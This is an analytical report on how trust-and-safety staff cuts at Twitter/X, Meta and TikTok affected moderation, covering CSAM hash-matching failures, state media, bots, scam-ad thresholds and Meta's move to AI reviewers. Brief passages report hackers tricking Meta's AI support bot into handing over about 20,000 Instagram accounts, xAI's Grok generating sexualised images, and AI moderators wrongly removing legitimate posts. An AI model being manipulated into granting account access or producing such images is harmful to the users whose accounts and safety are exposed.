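Child sexual abuse material is a better test of what staff cuts do than hate speech, because Twitter loosened its rules on hate speech at about the same time as it dismissed the people who enforced them. Twitter never relaxed its ban on child sexual abuse material, which is illegal, and Musk called removing it "priority #1" a month after he bought the company. He had also promised to defeat spam bots. Twitter did relax its treatment of state media, but outsiders could date that change to within a few weeks.

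The evidence varies in strength. State media from Russia, China and Iran clearly got more attention after Twitter stopped restricting it, and the date of that decision is known. Twitter also let through child abuse images that it should have recognised, and researchers found no fall in fake-account activity, although Musk had promised to act on both problems. There is no usable baseline for adult advertising or for X's own counts of suspended accounts.

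### How Twitter missed known abuse images

Blocking known child abuse images is one of the easiest jobs in trust and safety, because moderators don't have to weigh the context as they do with a slur. The standard matching tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. It converts a picture to greyscale at a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. Platforms compare the resulting code, called a hash, with hashes of known images from groups such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US. The match doesn't have to be exact, so PhotoDNA still recognises a copy that someone has resized or slightly altered.

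This check failed on Twitter in spring 2023. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 2023) investigated Instagram and Twitter accounts whose owners, apparently teenagers, sold sexual images of themselves. The study came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researches abuse of online services. The Observatory's system ran the pictures it collected from Twitter through PhotoDNA, reported any match to NCMEC and kept no copies.

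The researchers expected no matches, because Twitter should already have blocked any known image. But between 12 March and 20 May they found more than 40 in about 100,000 tweets, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). The rate across Twitter was surely much lower, because they had searched for terms that sellers used. Even so, Alex Stamos said in Stanford Law School's podcast *MC Weekly Update 5/6* that there might have been anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of such images on the service.

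The researchers no longer had any contacts on Twitter's safety team, and their first attempts to report the problem got no answer. An intermediary eventually put them in touch with the few remaining child safety staff, who fixed it. The problem seemed to be over by 20 May.

Stamos blamed the layoffs. In a second podcast, Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, he said a service had clearly broken and "there's a dashboard that nobody was looking at with a red light". His explanation is plausible because the company had lost four in five of its safety engineers, but he was guessing from outside the company.

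According to Catholic News Agency, Twitter told the researchers that the lists of known images contain some false positives, which its staff filter out by hand. Staff may have excluded genuine entries by mistake, which would also have let those images through. A few of the 40 matches may themselves have been false positives, since nobody at Stanford looked at the pictures. But Twitter's staff evidently found something to repair, so there was probably a real fault.

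The slow repair is better evidence of lost capacity than the fault, because software also breaks at well-staffed companies. Here, outsiders had to discover that a basic safeguard wasn't working and then struggled to find anyone to tell. The problem may have started before March. In February 2023, a New York Times review found widely circulated, previously identified abuse images on Twitter. It also found that the company had dismissed or lost most of its staff with experience of such material, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter continues to fail to curb child sexual abuse content*.

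Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls the failure an "apparent" regression. The caution is justified because the group had no comparable test from before the takeover. Twitter cut off the researchers' data access soon after the repair, so a similar test would be hard to run today. Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* reports that when they returned for a follow-up study, they could no longer check automatically whether known images were getting through.

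### The comparison with Instagram

The same investigation found bigger seller networks on Instagram, although Meta's layoffs had probably spared more of its engineers. Instagram's recommendation system led buyers from one seller to the next. When users searched for some of the sellers' hashtags, Instagram warned them that the results might show child abuse but let them view the results anyway. Meta found that a tool for sorting user reports of such material had broken.

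David Thiel thought Instagram's automated systems were looking for the wrong pattern. They were built to spot adults who approach children, but in this case teenagers were advertising to adults. Someone has to notice a new pattern before engineers can write software to detect it. Stamos had supervised a team at Facebook that investigated such patterns by hand, and said everyone he knew from it had since left or been fired.

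This fits the idea that Meta had come to rely too heavily on software, but nobody had measured these networks before the layoffs. Instagram's warning screen may have been a mistake from the start. Sellers' accounts also seemed to disappear faster from Twitter than from Instagram, despite Twitter's deeper cuts, possibly in part because Twitter allows legal adult content and some people who buy and sell it there urged others to report the underage accounts.

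Meta responded to the findings by saying that users saw child exploitation in fewer than one in 10,000 posts viewed. Stamos objected that this measure, known as prevalence, was the wrong one. Prevalence is useful for hate speech, where the aim is to keep people from seeing posts they don't want to see. But a teenager who sells an image to one willing buyer is harmed even if nobody else views the post, so prevalence could stay low while a criminal market grew.

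### X's own figures on child abuse

The fall in Twitter's proactive detection of this material after the takeover, from 90% to 75%, looks moderate, but it hides a larger shift:

- Before: 90 ÷ 10 = 9 items found by Twitter's own detection for each item from another source, such as a user report.
- After: 75 ÷ 25 = 3 items.

The percentages could mean that Twitter's own detection found two thirds less while other sources found as much as before, or that other sources found three times as much while Twitter's detection held steady. The percentages alone can't show which happened, or how much material everyone missed.

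X's answers on this subject also need some caution. X left several of eSafety's questions blank and later told eSafety that its answer on detecting livestreamed abuse had been wrong because of "an inadvertent error".

X prefers to cite its suspensions for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which it said rose from 2.3 million accounts in 2022 to 12.4 million in 2023. Suspension counts are as hard to interpret as removal counts. The fivefold increase suggests that X put real effort into this area, and it may well have caught more offenders. But the same people may have opened new accounts after each ban, and early in 2023 Twitter said that it was suspending accounts for engaging with this material as well as for posting it.

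Twitter suspended 12.4 million accounts in the same year that known images got past its most basic check, so a high number of suspensions does not prove that the safeguards were working.

Australia's newer reporting scheme doesn't settle the question either, because X was not among the eight providers that eSafety ordered in 2024 to report on child sexual exploitation every six months (eSafety Commissioner, *A baseline for online safety transparency*). Matching against known images also can't detect new ones, such as the estimated 3 million sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok generated in late 2025 (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026).

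### State media after Twitter lifted its restrictions

In August 2020, Twitter began labelling state media accounts from several countries and stopped recommending their tweets. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it also limited the reach of Russian government accounts.

Twitter dropped both protections in spring 2023. The Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab noticed that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets had begun gaining followers in late March after stagnation or decline. This suggested that Twitter had quietly lifted its limits on them. Twitter removed the labels around 21 April.

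NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared the 90 days before the labels disappeared with the 90 days after. Likes and reposts on the English-language accounts of state outlets from the three countries rose by about 70%.

This comparison could understate or overstate the effect. Twitter seems to have lifted the limits about three weeks before it removed the labels, so they were already gone for part of the "before" period, which would make the rise look too small. But the "after" period included the Wagner group's mutiny in Russia in June, which drew attention to anyone reporting on Russia. The measure also counts total engagement, so the outlets could have raised it by posting more. Similar outlets that had never carried labels would have made a useful comparison group.

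The European Commission's 2023 study of Russian disinformation tracked Kremlin-linked accounts on several large platforms. It found that their average engagement on Twitter rose by 36% between January and May 2023, and attributed the rise to the dismantling of Twitter's safety standards. Average engagement per post is a better measure here than total engagement because an account can't raise it just by posting more. But the study also found that the accounts' audiences had grown across platforms during 2022, so some of the increase may have been part of an existing trend.

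Both studies are evidence that Twitter's restrictions had held these outlets back. They are weaker evidence about staffing, because a company can lift a restriction however many employees it has. The effect of losing investigators would be easier to see in covert propaganda, where someone first has to work out which accounts a government runs. Stamos said Twitter had worked with the Stanford researchers on covert Chinese and Russian operations before it cut off their access.

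### Bots and coordinated accounts

In April 2022, Musk tweeted that if his bid succeeded, "we will defeat the spam bots or die trying!" Hickey and colleagues tested this promise in the 2025 paper that also contains their longest count of hate speech. They used three measures to look for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike among the 3.1 million accounts in their baseline sample of ordinary English posts.

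| Measure | What links two accounts | Accounts found |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | Each wrote a post with the same three or more hashtags in the same order | 4,846 |
| Reposts | They reposted unusually similar sets of posts | 3,969 |
| Timing | They were active in the same half-hours unusually often | 4,374 |

The coordinated accounts did not post significantly more or less after the takeover by any of the three measures. Reposts and likes per post did not fall significantly for the repost and timing groups, and the hashtag group got more reposts per post.

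The repost and timing measures picked out many of the same accounts, so the results amount to about two independent checks. The measures also flag some accounts that aren't hiding anything. The timing measure flagged the National Basketball Association's official account, and one hashtag cluster was about the South Korean band BTS. Other clusters promoted World Cup betting, which looks much more like spam.

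A bigger weakness is that the comparison seems to include only accounts that posted both before and after the purchase. If so, it left out any bots that Twitter removed straight away and the new ones that replaced them. The result is good evidence that the surviving networks carried on as before, but weaker evidence about the total number of fake accounts.

To test whether the total number of bots had risen, the researchers also used Botometer X, which scores accounts from 0 (human) to 5 (clearly automated). They scored 100 random accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after it, and the later group scored significantly higher. When they drew accounts from random posts instead, which gives more weight to accounts that post often, the increase was not significant. There may therefore have been more bots after the purchase without bots writing a larger share of posts, but this is tentative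 because the samples had only 100 accounts each.

Posts with "cashtags", such as $ETH for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had been declining before the purchase and rose after it. Accounts that use cashtags have higher bot scores on average, but cryptocurrency prices also recovered in early 2023, which would make real people post about cryptocurrency more. Hickey and colleagues call cashtags a weak measure.

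The data end in June 2023, so they can't show whether X reduced bots later. In roughly the first seven months of Musk's ownership, none of these measures showed the drop in bots he had promised.

### Adult advertising

Twitter allowed users to post pornography but banned it in advertisements. In *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) checked how well Twitter enforced the ban between July and December 2022. They collected 1% of all tweets, picked out 34,606 created with Twitter's advertising tools, and looked two weeks later to see which were gone.

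About 38% of the advertisements broke the ban, and roughly 63% of those were gone within two weeks. About two thirds of the ones that stayed up consisted of a full stop followed by a string of sexual words, which a simple rule could have caught. Users could also write ordinary unpaid tweets with the advertising tools, so some of these may not have been advertisements, although the researchers think this was rare.

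The daily share of all advertisements that disappeared rose from about 28% to 44% after the takeover. Twitter may have become stricter, but adult advertising, which it banned, also increased during those weeks, and that alone would raise the share. Some advertisers may also have deleted their own tweets. Vekaria and colleagues conclude that moderation got worse after the layoffs. To support that, they would need to show that Twitter removed a smaller share of adult advertisements after November than before, but they give this share only for the full six months.

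The differences between languages are clearer. Twitter removed 24% of the adult advertisements in Arabic and 21% in Indonesian, but only about 3% (5 of 176) in Japanese. The researchers suspect a shortage of moderators who could read those languages. Most of the data predate the layoffs, though, so the shortage may have existed before Musk arrived.

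## Meta's higher removal thresholds and the move to AI reviewers

Meta publishes far more about its enforcement than X does, so outsiders can follow its changes of 2025 and 2026 almost quarter by quarter. In January 2025, Meta made it harder for its software to remove posts, and in 2026 it began replacing human reviewers with AI on a large scale. Meta reports that wrongful removals fell, but the share of Facebook views that were of violent content roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. Meta has attributed part of that rise to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

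### The January 2025 changes

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the changes as a return to Meta's "roots around free expression". Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and narrowed its rules on hateful conduct (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). For example, users may now call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

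Meta also changed how it enforced the rules it kept. Its software would now look mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For milder violations, Meta would rely more on user reports. It would also require more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the video that, as a trade-off, Meta would miss more harmful content.

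An insult can stay online because Meta's rules now permit it or because its software fails to remove it despite the rules. Only in the second case do views of the insult count toward prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. After a rule is loosened, prevalence can therefore stay level while users see more of the insults it once banned.

### What a higher threshold costs

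The invented numbers below show what happens when a company raises one classifier's threshold. In this example, users posted 1,200 violations in total.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Removed rightly | 900 | 582 |
| Removed wrongly | 100 | 18 |
| Precision | 90% | 97% |
| Recall | 75% | 48.5% |

Wrong removals fall from 100 to 18, which spares 82 harmless posts, but 318 more violations stay up, nearly four for each wrongful removal avoided.

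Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the content. If the 318 posts are mild insults, many people would accept it. If they are scams, a single one can cost a victim their savings, so Meta's decision to treat severe violations differently makes sense. User reports can catch some of the 318, but only after somebody has seen the post, and members of a group who enjoy abusive posts are unlikely to report them.

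Besides raising thresholds, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Like higher thresholds, these steps let more violations through. Meta also gave some classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate, which can reduce mistakes without missing more violations.

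The change had support outside Meta. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated moderation causes. EFF (2025) pointed to reports that these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the looser restrictions to everyone's speech, not just to speech on contentious topics in US politics.

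### Fewer mistakes, by Meta's count

Meta reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By the summer, it had cut them by more than 75% "on a weekly basis", according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

These figures seem to count mistaken removals, not the share of removals that were mistaken. A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts, without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) pointed out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first figure.

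Removals fell. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Its spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and its fake account removals fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. These are worldwide totals, so they can't be compared directly with the US figures on mistakes. Users also appealed less and Meta restored fewer posts, but both would happen if Meta removed less, even if its accuracy hadn't improved.

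Precision is a better measure. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision for that quarter as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives it as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

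Instagram's precision therefore probably improved by several points within a year. How much Facebook improved depends on where in the 80% to 90% range it started. If it started at 80%, Meta more than halved Facebook's error rate, but if it started at 90%, precision barely changed. The 2024 estimate also left out large spam attacks, and it isn't clear whether the later figures leave them out too.

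Meta emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This percentage would be low under almost any policy, because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. With "hundreds of billions" of posts in the quarter, it could still mean 200 million or more wrongful removals.

The highlights of these reports give precision but not recall, though Facebook reported recall of 52% to the EU for its automated moderation.

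### More views of violent content on Facebook

Meta reported little change in the prevalence of most types of violation. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines the figures and explanations from successive reports.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Last quarter before the changes |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
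| Q2 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new labelling procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation of the increase in the second quarter of 2025 is the clearest evidence that the new approach allowed more harmful content, because a company is unlikely to blame its own policy without cause. Meta also said it had since taken steps to limit the increase, including better guidance for enforcement.

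It is unknown how much of the tripling since late 2024 came from that policy. Prevalence more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, but part of that rise may come from better labelling. In the fourth quarter, Meta adjusted its detection software and prevalence fell by about a fifth, so the level depends partly on Meta's detection efforts. The rise in 2026 may well reflect wars and other news, since prevalence on Instagram also rose, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. But Meta's planned switch to AI tools for measuring prevalence makes the comparison with 2025 less certain.

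Other categories moved less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The figure includes only cases that a labeller can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It would therefore miss a cruel joke that only the victim's classmates understand, though Meta most needs users to report such abuse.

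Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026. Meta credits large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with closing gaps in enforcement. This supports the case for newer AI, although the change in measurement applies to these figures too.

Social Media Today noted that Meta's estimate of fake accounts rose from 3% of Facebook's monthly users in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second. In its report to the EU, Meta (2026) estimated that they made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. The two pairs of figures are based on different definitions of a user, and 5% was also Meta's usual estimate for years before 2025.

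Social Media Today objected that Meta was choosing to let through content its systems could detect, then presenting the fall in removals as a success. The objection seems fair for milder violations, since Meta had announced that it would let such content through. Narrower rules may also explain part of the fall.

All of these figures are Meta's measurements of its own work. In an outside survey in 2025, the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out questioned about 7,000 users in 86 countries, and roughly one in six reported experiencing gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have had worse experiences than most users. There was also no matching survey from before the changes, so the results are better evidence that people are suffering serious abuse than that the abuse increased.

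### The threshold for scam advertisers

Fraud and scams were on Meta's list of severe violations, but internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025 suggest that the company chose to miss more fraudulent advertisers rather than wrongly ban legitimate ones. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the software suspected fraud but was less certain, Meta charged the advertiser higher prices to discourage it from advertising.

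If the software's scores are accurate, about 90 out of 100 advertisers that it scores at 90% are frauds. With a 95% threshold, Meta would keep all 100 as customers and earn more from each ad they still bought. A wrongful ban can ruin an honest small business, so some caution is reasonable. But Meta could have suspended these advertisers until they proved who they were.

Reuters reported that, according to another document, from February 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $90 billion, so the limit would have been about $135 million. Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

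The revenue limit is harder to defend than the 95% threshold because it has nothing to do with accuracy. Even if the software were right about every advertiser, the team would have to stop issuing bans once they had cost Meta too much revenue.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a "selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

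That decline is relevant evidence, although people may also report less if they think nobody will act. Meta later reported that it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like other removal counts and proactive rates, these numbers don't show how many scams it missed. They also don't show whether the threshold or the revenue limit has changed.

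### How quickly Meta replaced human review

In early 2025, Meta was testing LLMs and using them to clear review queues of posts that were very likely harmless. This saved reviewers time without taking any posts down. By the end of the year, Meta was planning for less human review.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside firms for moderation. Those firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to switch to the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods. People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most important decisions.

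Meta reported impressive early results. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre system may be an improvement for users whose language few moderators can read.

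Three months later, the change was happening much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise this to over 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the new systems were better.

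The 90% figure refers to tasks and not to people. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, puts staff in the headline but tasks in the text, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also limits the plan to certain types of content. The difference matters because the remaining cases should be the hardest. Suppose each of them takes five times as long as an easy one. The hardest 10% of cases would then take:

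(10 × 5) ÷ (10 × 5 + 90 × 1) ≈ 36% of the original review time

Under that assumption, a company that automated 90% of the tasks and dismissed 90% of the reviewers would have less than a third of the people it needed.

Meta trains the LLMs on past decisions by human reviewers, The Decoder reported, so it still depends on people for new training data. It also needs experienced reviewers for testing, because it compares each system's decisions with theirs before using the system.

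AI reviewers can also create a new kind of common-cause failure, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake every time, whereas two people who misread the same post may do so for different reasons. If Meta also uses that model to measure prevalence, its estimates could miss the same posts that enforcement missed. Meta hasn't disclosed whether it keeps enforcement and measurement separate.

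Meta's support software has already failed in this way. The AI support assistant it launched alongside the March announcement could reset passwords and help users report abuse or find out how to appeal. In June, hackers tricked the company's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Hutchinson. A trick that works on a bot can work thousands of times, whereas someone who fools a human support worker generally has to start again with the next one.

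### Job cuts across Meta in 2026

Meta hoped to replace other workers besides reviewers. In August 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior managers had devised in January. They considered scenarios in which AI would take over much of the daily work and some teams would shrink by as much as 60%.

Meta planned job cuts in May and November. Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round hours before the first, but Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs on 20 May, roughly 10% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta confirmed the plan, including the 60% cuts to some teams, but said it had never intended to cut the whole company by that much. It declined to name the teams and said several major units were excluded, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to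 Replace Staff with AI*. The investigation therefore can't show how many of the lost jobs were in trust and safety.

It does show that Meta had been too optimistic about AI elsewhere. Code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or upgraded features rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. Zuckerberg told employees in July that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had progressed more slowly than he had expected.

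Judging one post against a written rule is a much narrower task than running a software project, so current AI may be better suited to moderation. But an overloaded engineering team would be slower to notice and fix a faulty classifier, as Twitter's image-matching failure showed.

### Complaints about wrongful removals

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian reported that Meta employees called their moderation operations "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré (2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*) reads the same report as saying that some teams still had half or two-thirds of their staff, which would be a smaller loss. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

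The employees complained mainly that the AI removes too much. They said it misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down legitimate posts that users then struggle to get restored. The Decoder reported that an insider had already complained in June that the models were removing or hiding harmless content.

This is the reverse of what Twitter's critics feared after its layoffs, and the problem Meta had set out to fix in January 2025. Losing reviewers can lead to either kind of error, because fewer people are left to correct a strict system that removes harmless posts or a lenient one that misses abuse. Harrison Dupré also cites reporting that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them, so Meta may be making both kinds of error.

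Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If that is right, the new systems improve both figures, whereas changing the removal threshold improves one but worsens the other. For example, if human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly, the AI would remove 990 rightly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

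An average can hide serious problems, though. Suppose the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than humans in the languages that account for 90% of all human mistakes, and 50% more in the rest. Relative to humans, its total would be:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 1.50 = 0.87

That is exactly 13% fewer mistakes, even though users of the smaller languages would be much worse off. So Meta's claim and its employees' complaints can both be true. To settle the matter, Meta would need to publish the test results by language and type of violation, and explain how it chose the posts and defined a mistake.

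The results from Meta's "latest tests" may also be old. Meta gave the same two percentages in June, so either the tests were not new or the AI made no measurable progress in five months.

Some outside evidence suggests that wrongful removals have increased. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate. But more people may have learned to report their cases to the group, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules. Meta's own precision figures show no decline through June 2026, but they don't cover the months just before the employees' complaints in November.

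### TikTok's cuts

TikTok also cut trust and safety jobs in both 2025 and 2026. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (Lo, 2026) reports that the company dismissed at least a dozen people in Singapore in February 2025 and made another round of cuts in July 2026. In August 2025, it also put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk.

The biggest known cuts of 2026 are at TikTok in Dublin. Early reports put them at about 300 jobs, but by August TikTok was considering cutting 667 of its more than 2,000 workers in Ireland, according to Outlook Business (2026). It also promised hundreds of new specialist safety roles there, so the net loss could be much smaller. TikTok's separate US venture announced it would lay off 250 people and close a Nashville office that housed part of its moderation team.

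Some of TikTok's layoffs that summer were outside trust and safety. The more than 450 jobs lost in Indonesia, for example, were in the technology unit of its shopping business.

Unlike Meta, TikTok did not say that AI was replacing these workers. It described the July cuts as a reorganisation to concentrate staff in key locations, and added that it would keep improving safety through "the latest technological innovations". Concentrating staff could make training and quality checks more consistent, but TikTok could also lose people who know local slang and politics, as Twitter did in Australia through its cuts.

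## Advertisers, regulators and researchers as outside checks

Advertisers did far more financial damage to X after the takeover than any regulator did, but X kept cutting moderators as its revenue fell. Regulators fined X for misleading users and withholding information, but never for dismissing safety staff. Researchers lost much of the data they had used to measure the effects of the cuts, which also weakened regulators, who rely partly on researchers' evidence.

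### The fall in X's advertising revenue

Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, its last full year as a public company, according to Fortune. After Musk took it private, reliable figures were scarce until 2026, when his rocket company, SpaceX, prepared to go public. SpaceX had by then acquired xAI, which owned X, so it had to tell investors how X's advertising business was doing.

| Period | Advertising revenue | Where the figure comes from |
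|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | Twitter's accounts |
| 2023 | about $2.5 billion | Estimate made before the year ended |
| 2024 | $595 million less than in 2023 | SpaceX's prospectus |
| 2025 | $116 million more than in 2024 | SpaceX's prospectus |
| First half of 2026 | $710 million, 18% less than a year earlier | SpaceX's results |

The 2023 figure is the weakest, because Fortune (2023) reported it from unnamed sources and an X executive called it incomplete. If it is right, X earned about $1.9 billion from advertising in 2024 and $2.0 billion in 2025, or 55% less than in 2021. A comparison that doesn't depend on that figure shows a similar decline. X earned $367 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, 66% less than the $1.08 billion Twitter earned in the same quarter of 2022, according to Engadget's *We just got our first real look*.

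The fall was even steeper in Britain, where X's revenue dropped by 66% in 2023 and by another 58% in 2024, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a drop of about 86% over the two years.

In its prospectus, SpaceX attributed the 2024 fall to "the loss of advertising partners for X". It did not say why they had left, and the safety cuts are only one possible reason. Musk had also publicly told advertisers, with expletives, to stay away. Buyers of blue ticks had impersonated companies, X had started selling an ad-free subscription, and its audience was shrinking.

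In a 2024 survey by the market research firm Kantar, only 4% of marketers thought that advertising on X was safe for their brands. The share planning to spend less there in 2025 was 26 percentage points higher than the share planning to spend more. But X's advertising revenue rose slightly that year.

One explanation is that some advertisers were afraid of Musk, who had a key role in the Trump administration early that year. Reuters' *X to report first annual ad revenue growth since Musk's takeover* (2025) quotes a view that some of the year's growth was "being driven by fear". The research firm Emarketer expected growth of 16.5%, or about $320 million, but X achieved only about a third of that. If fear did bring back some of the money, X did not have to improve its safeguards to get it.

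In January 2026, X's head of advertising said that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned. That may be true, but revenue still fell over the next six months, so many of them probably spent less than before. Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026) lists the ten biggest US advertisers on X that year, as estimated by the data firm Sensor Tower. They include Comcast, Amazon and Google, but also two of Musk's own companies, xAI and SpaceX.

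In 2024 alone, X lost advertising revenue worth about nine times the $67 million a year that its 224 missing safety engineers would have cost at the salaries assumed earlier. X might have lost the advertisers even if it had kept the engineers, because Musk's own behaviour also drove them away.

Advertisers' interests also differ from those of users. An advertiser mainly wants its ads kept away from slurs, and a platform can do that by moving the ads and leaving the slurs up, which doesn't help the people the slurs target. In December 2022, for example, Twitter introduced controls that let advertisers keep their ads away from posts containing words they chose.

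### X's lawsuits against advertisers and critics

X responded to the loss of advertisers by suing some of them. In 2024, it accused the World Federation of Advertisers and companies such as Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive of an illegal boycott, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). The federation ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which its members had founded in 2019 to protect their brands from association with harmful content. A company can decide on its own to stop advertising on X, but US antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to withhold their business. X claimed that GARM had organised such an agreement.

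Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. According to the American Antitrust Institute, she found that X had shown neither harm to competition nor "antitrust injury". Antitrust injury is a loss that results from reduced competition, so a company can't sue under antitrust law just because its customers preferred a rival.

X appealed, and the US Justice Department backed it in August (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The appeal against Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands was still pending in November. The brands argued that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

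By then X had already got much of what it wanted, because the federation had announced it was closing GARM within days of the lawsuit. In a settlement made public on 29 July 2026, the federation also agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). Advertisers can still leave X individually, but they no longer have GARM's shared definitions of harmful content.

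The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, investigated more than a dozen media and advertising groups over similar boycott claims. In April 2026, an FTC lawyer told a court that the agency was negotiating settlements with targets of the investigation, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026).

The FTC had less success against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had criticised X. A judge blocked its demand for information in August 2025, finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". The FTC later withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a similar one, according to the group's president (Carusone, in *Fight, Don't Fold*).

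X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published early counts of slurs on Twitter. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. X appealed, and one appeals court judge doubted that such groups could be liable for publishing true information (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

X has lost both of these cases so far, but a lawsuit can discourage criticism even if it fails, because the defendant may have to pay lawyers for years.

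### What the law requires, and what regulators punished

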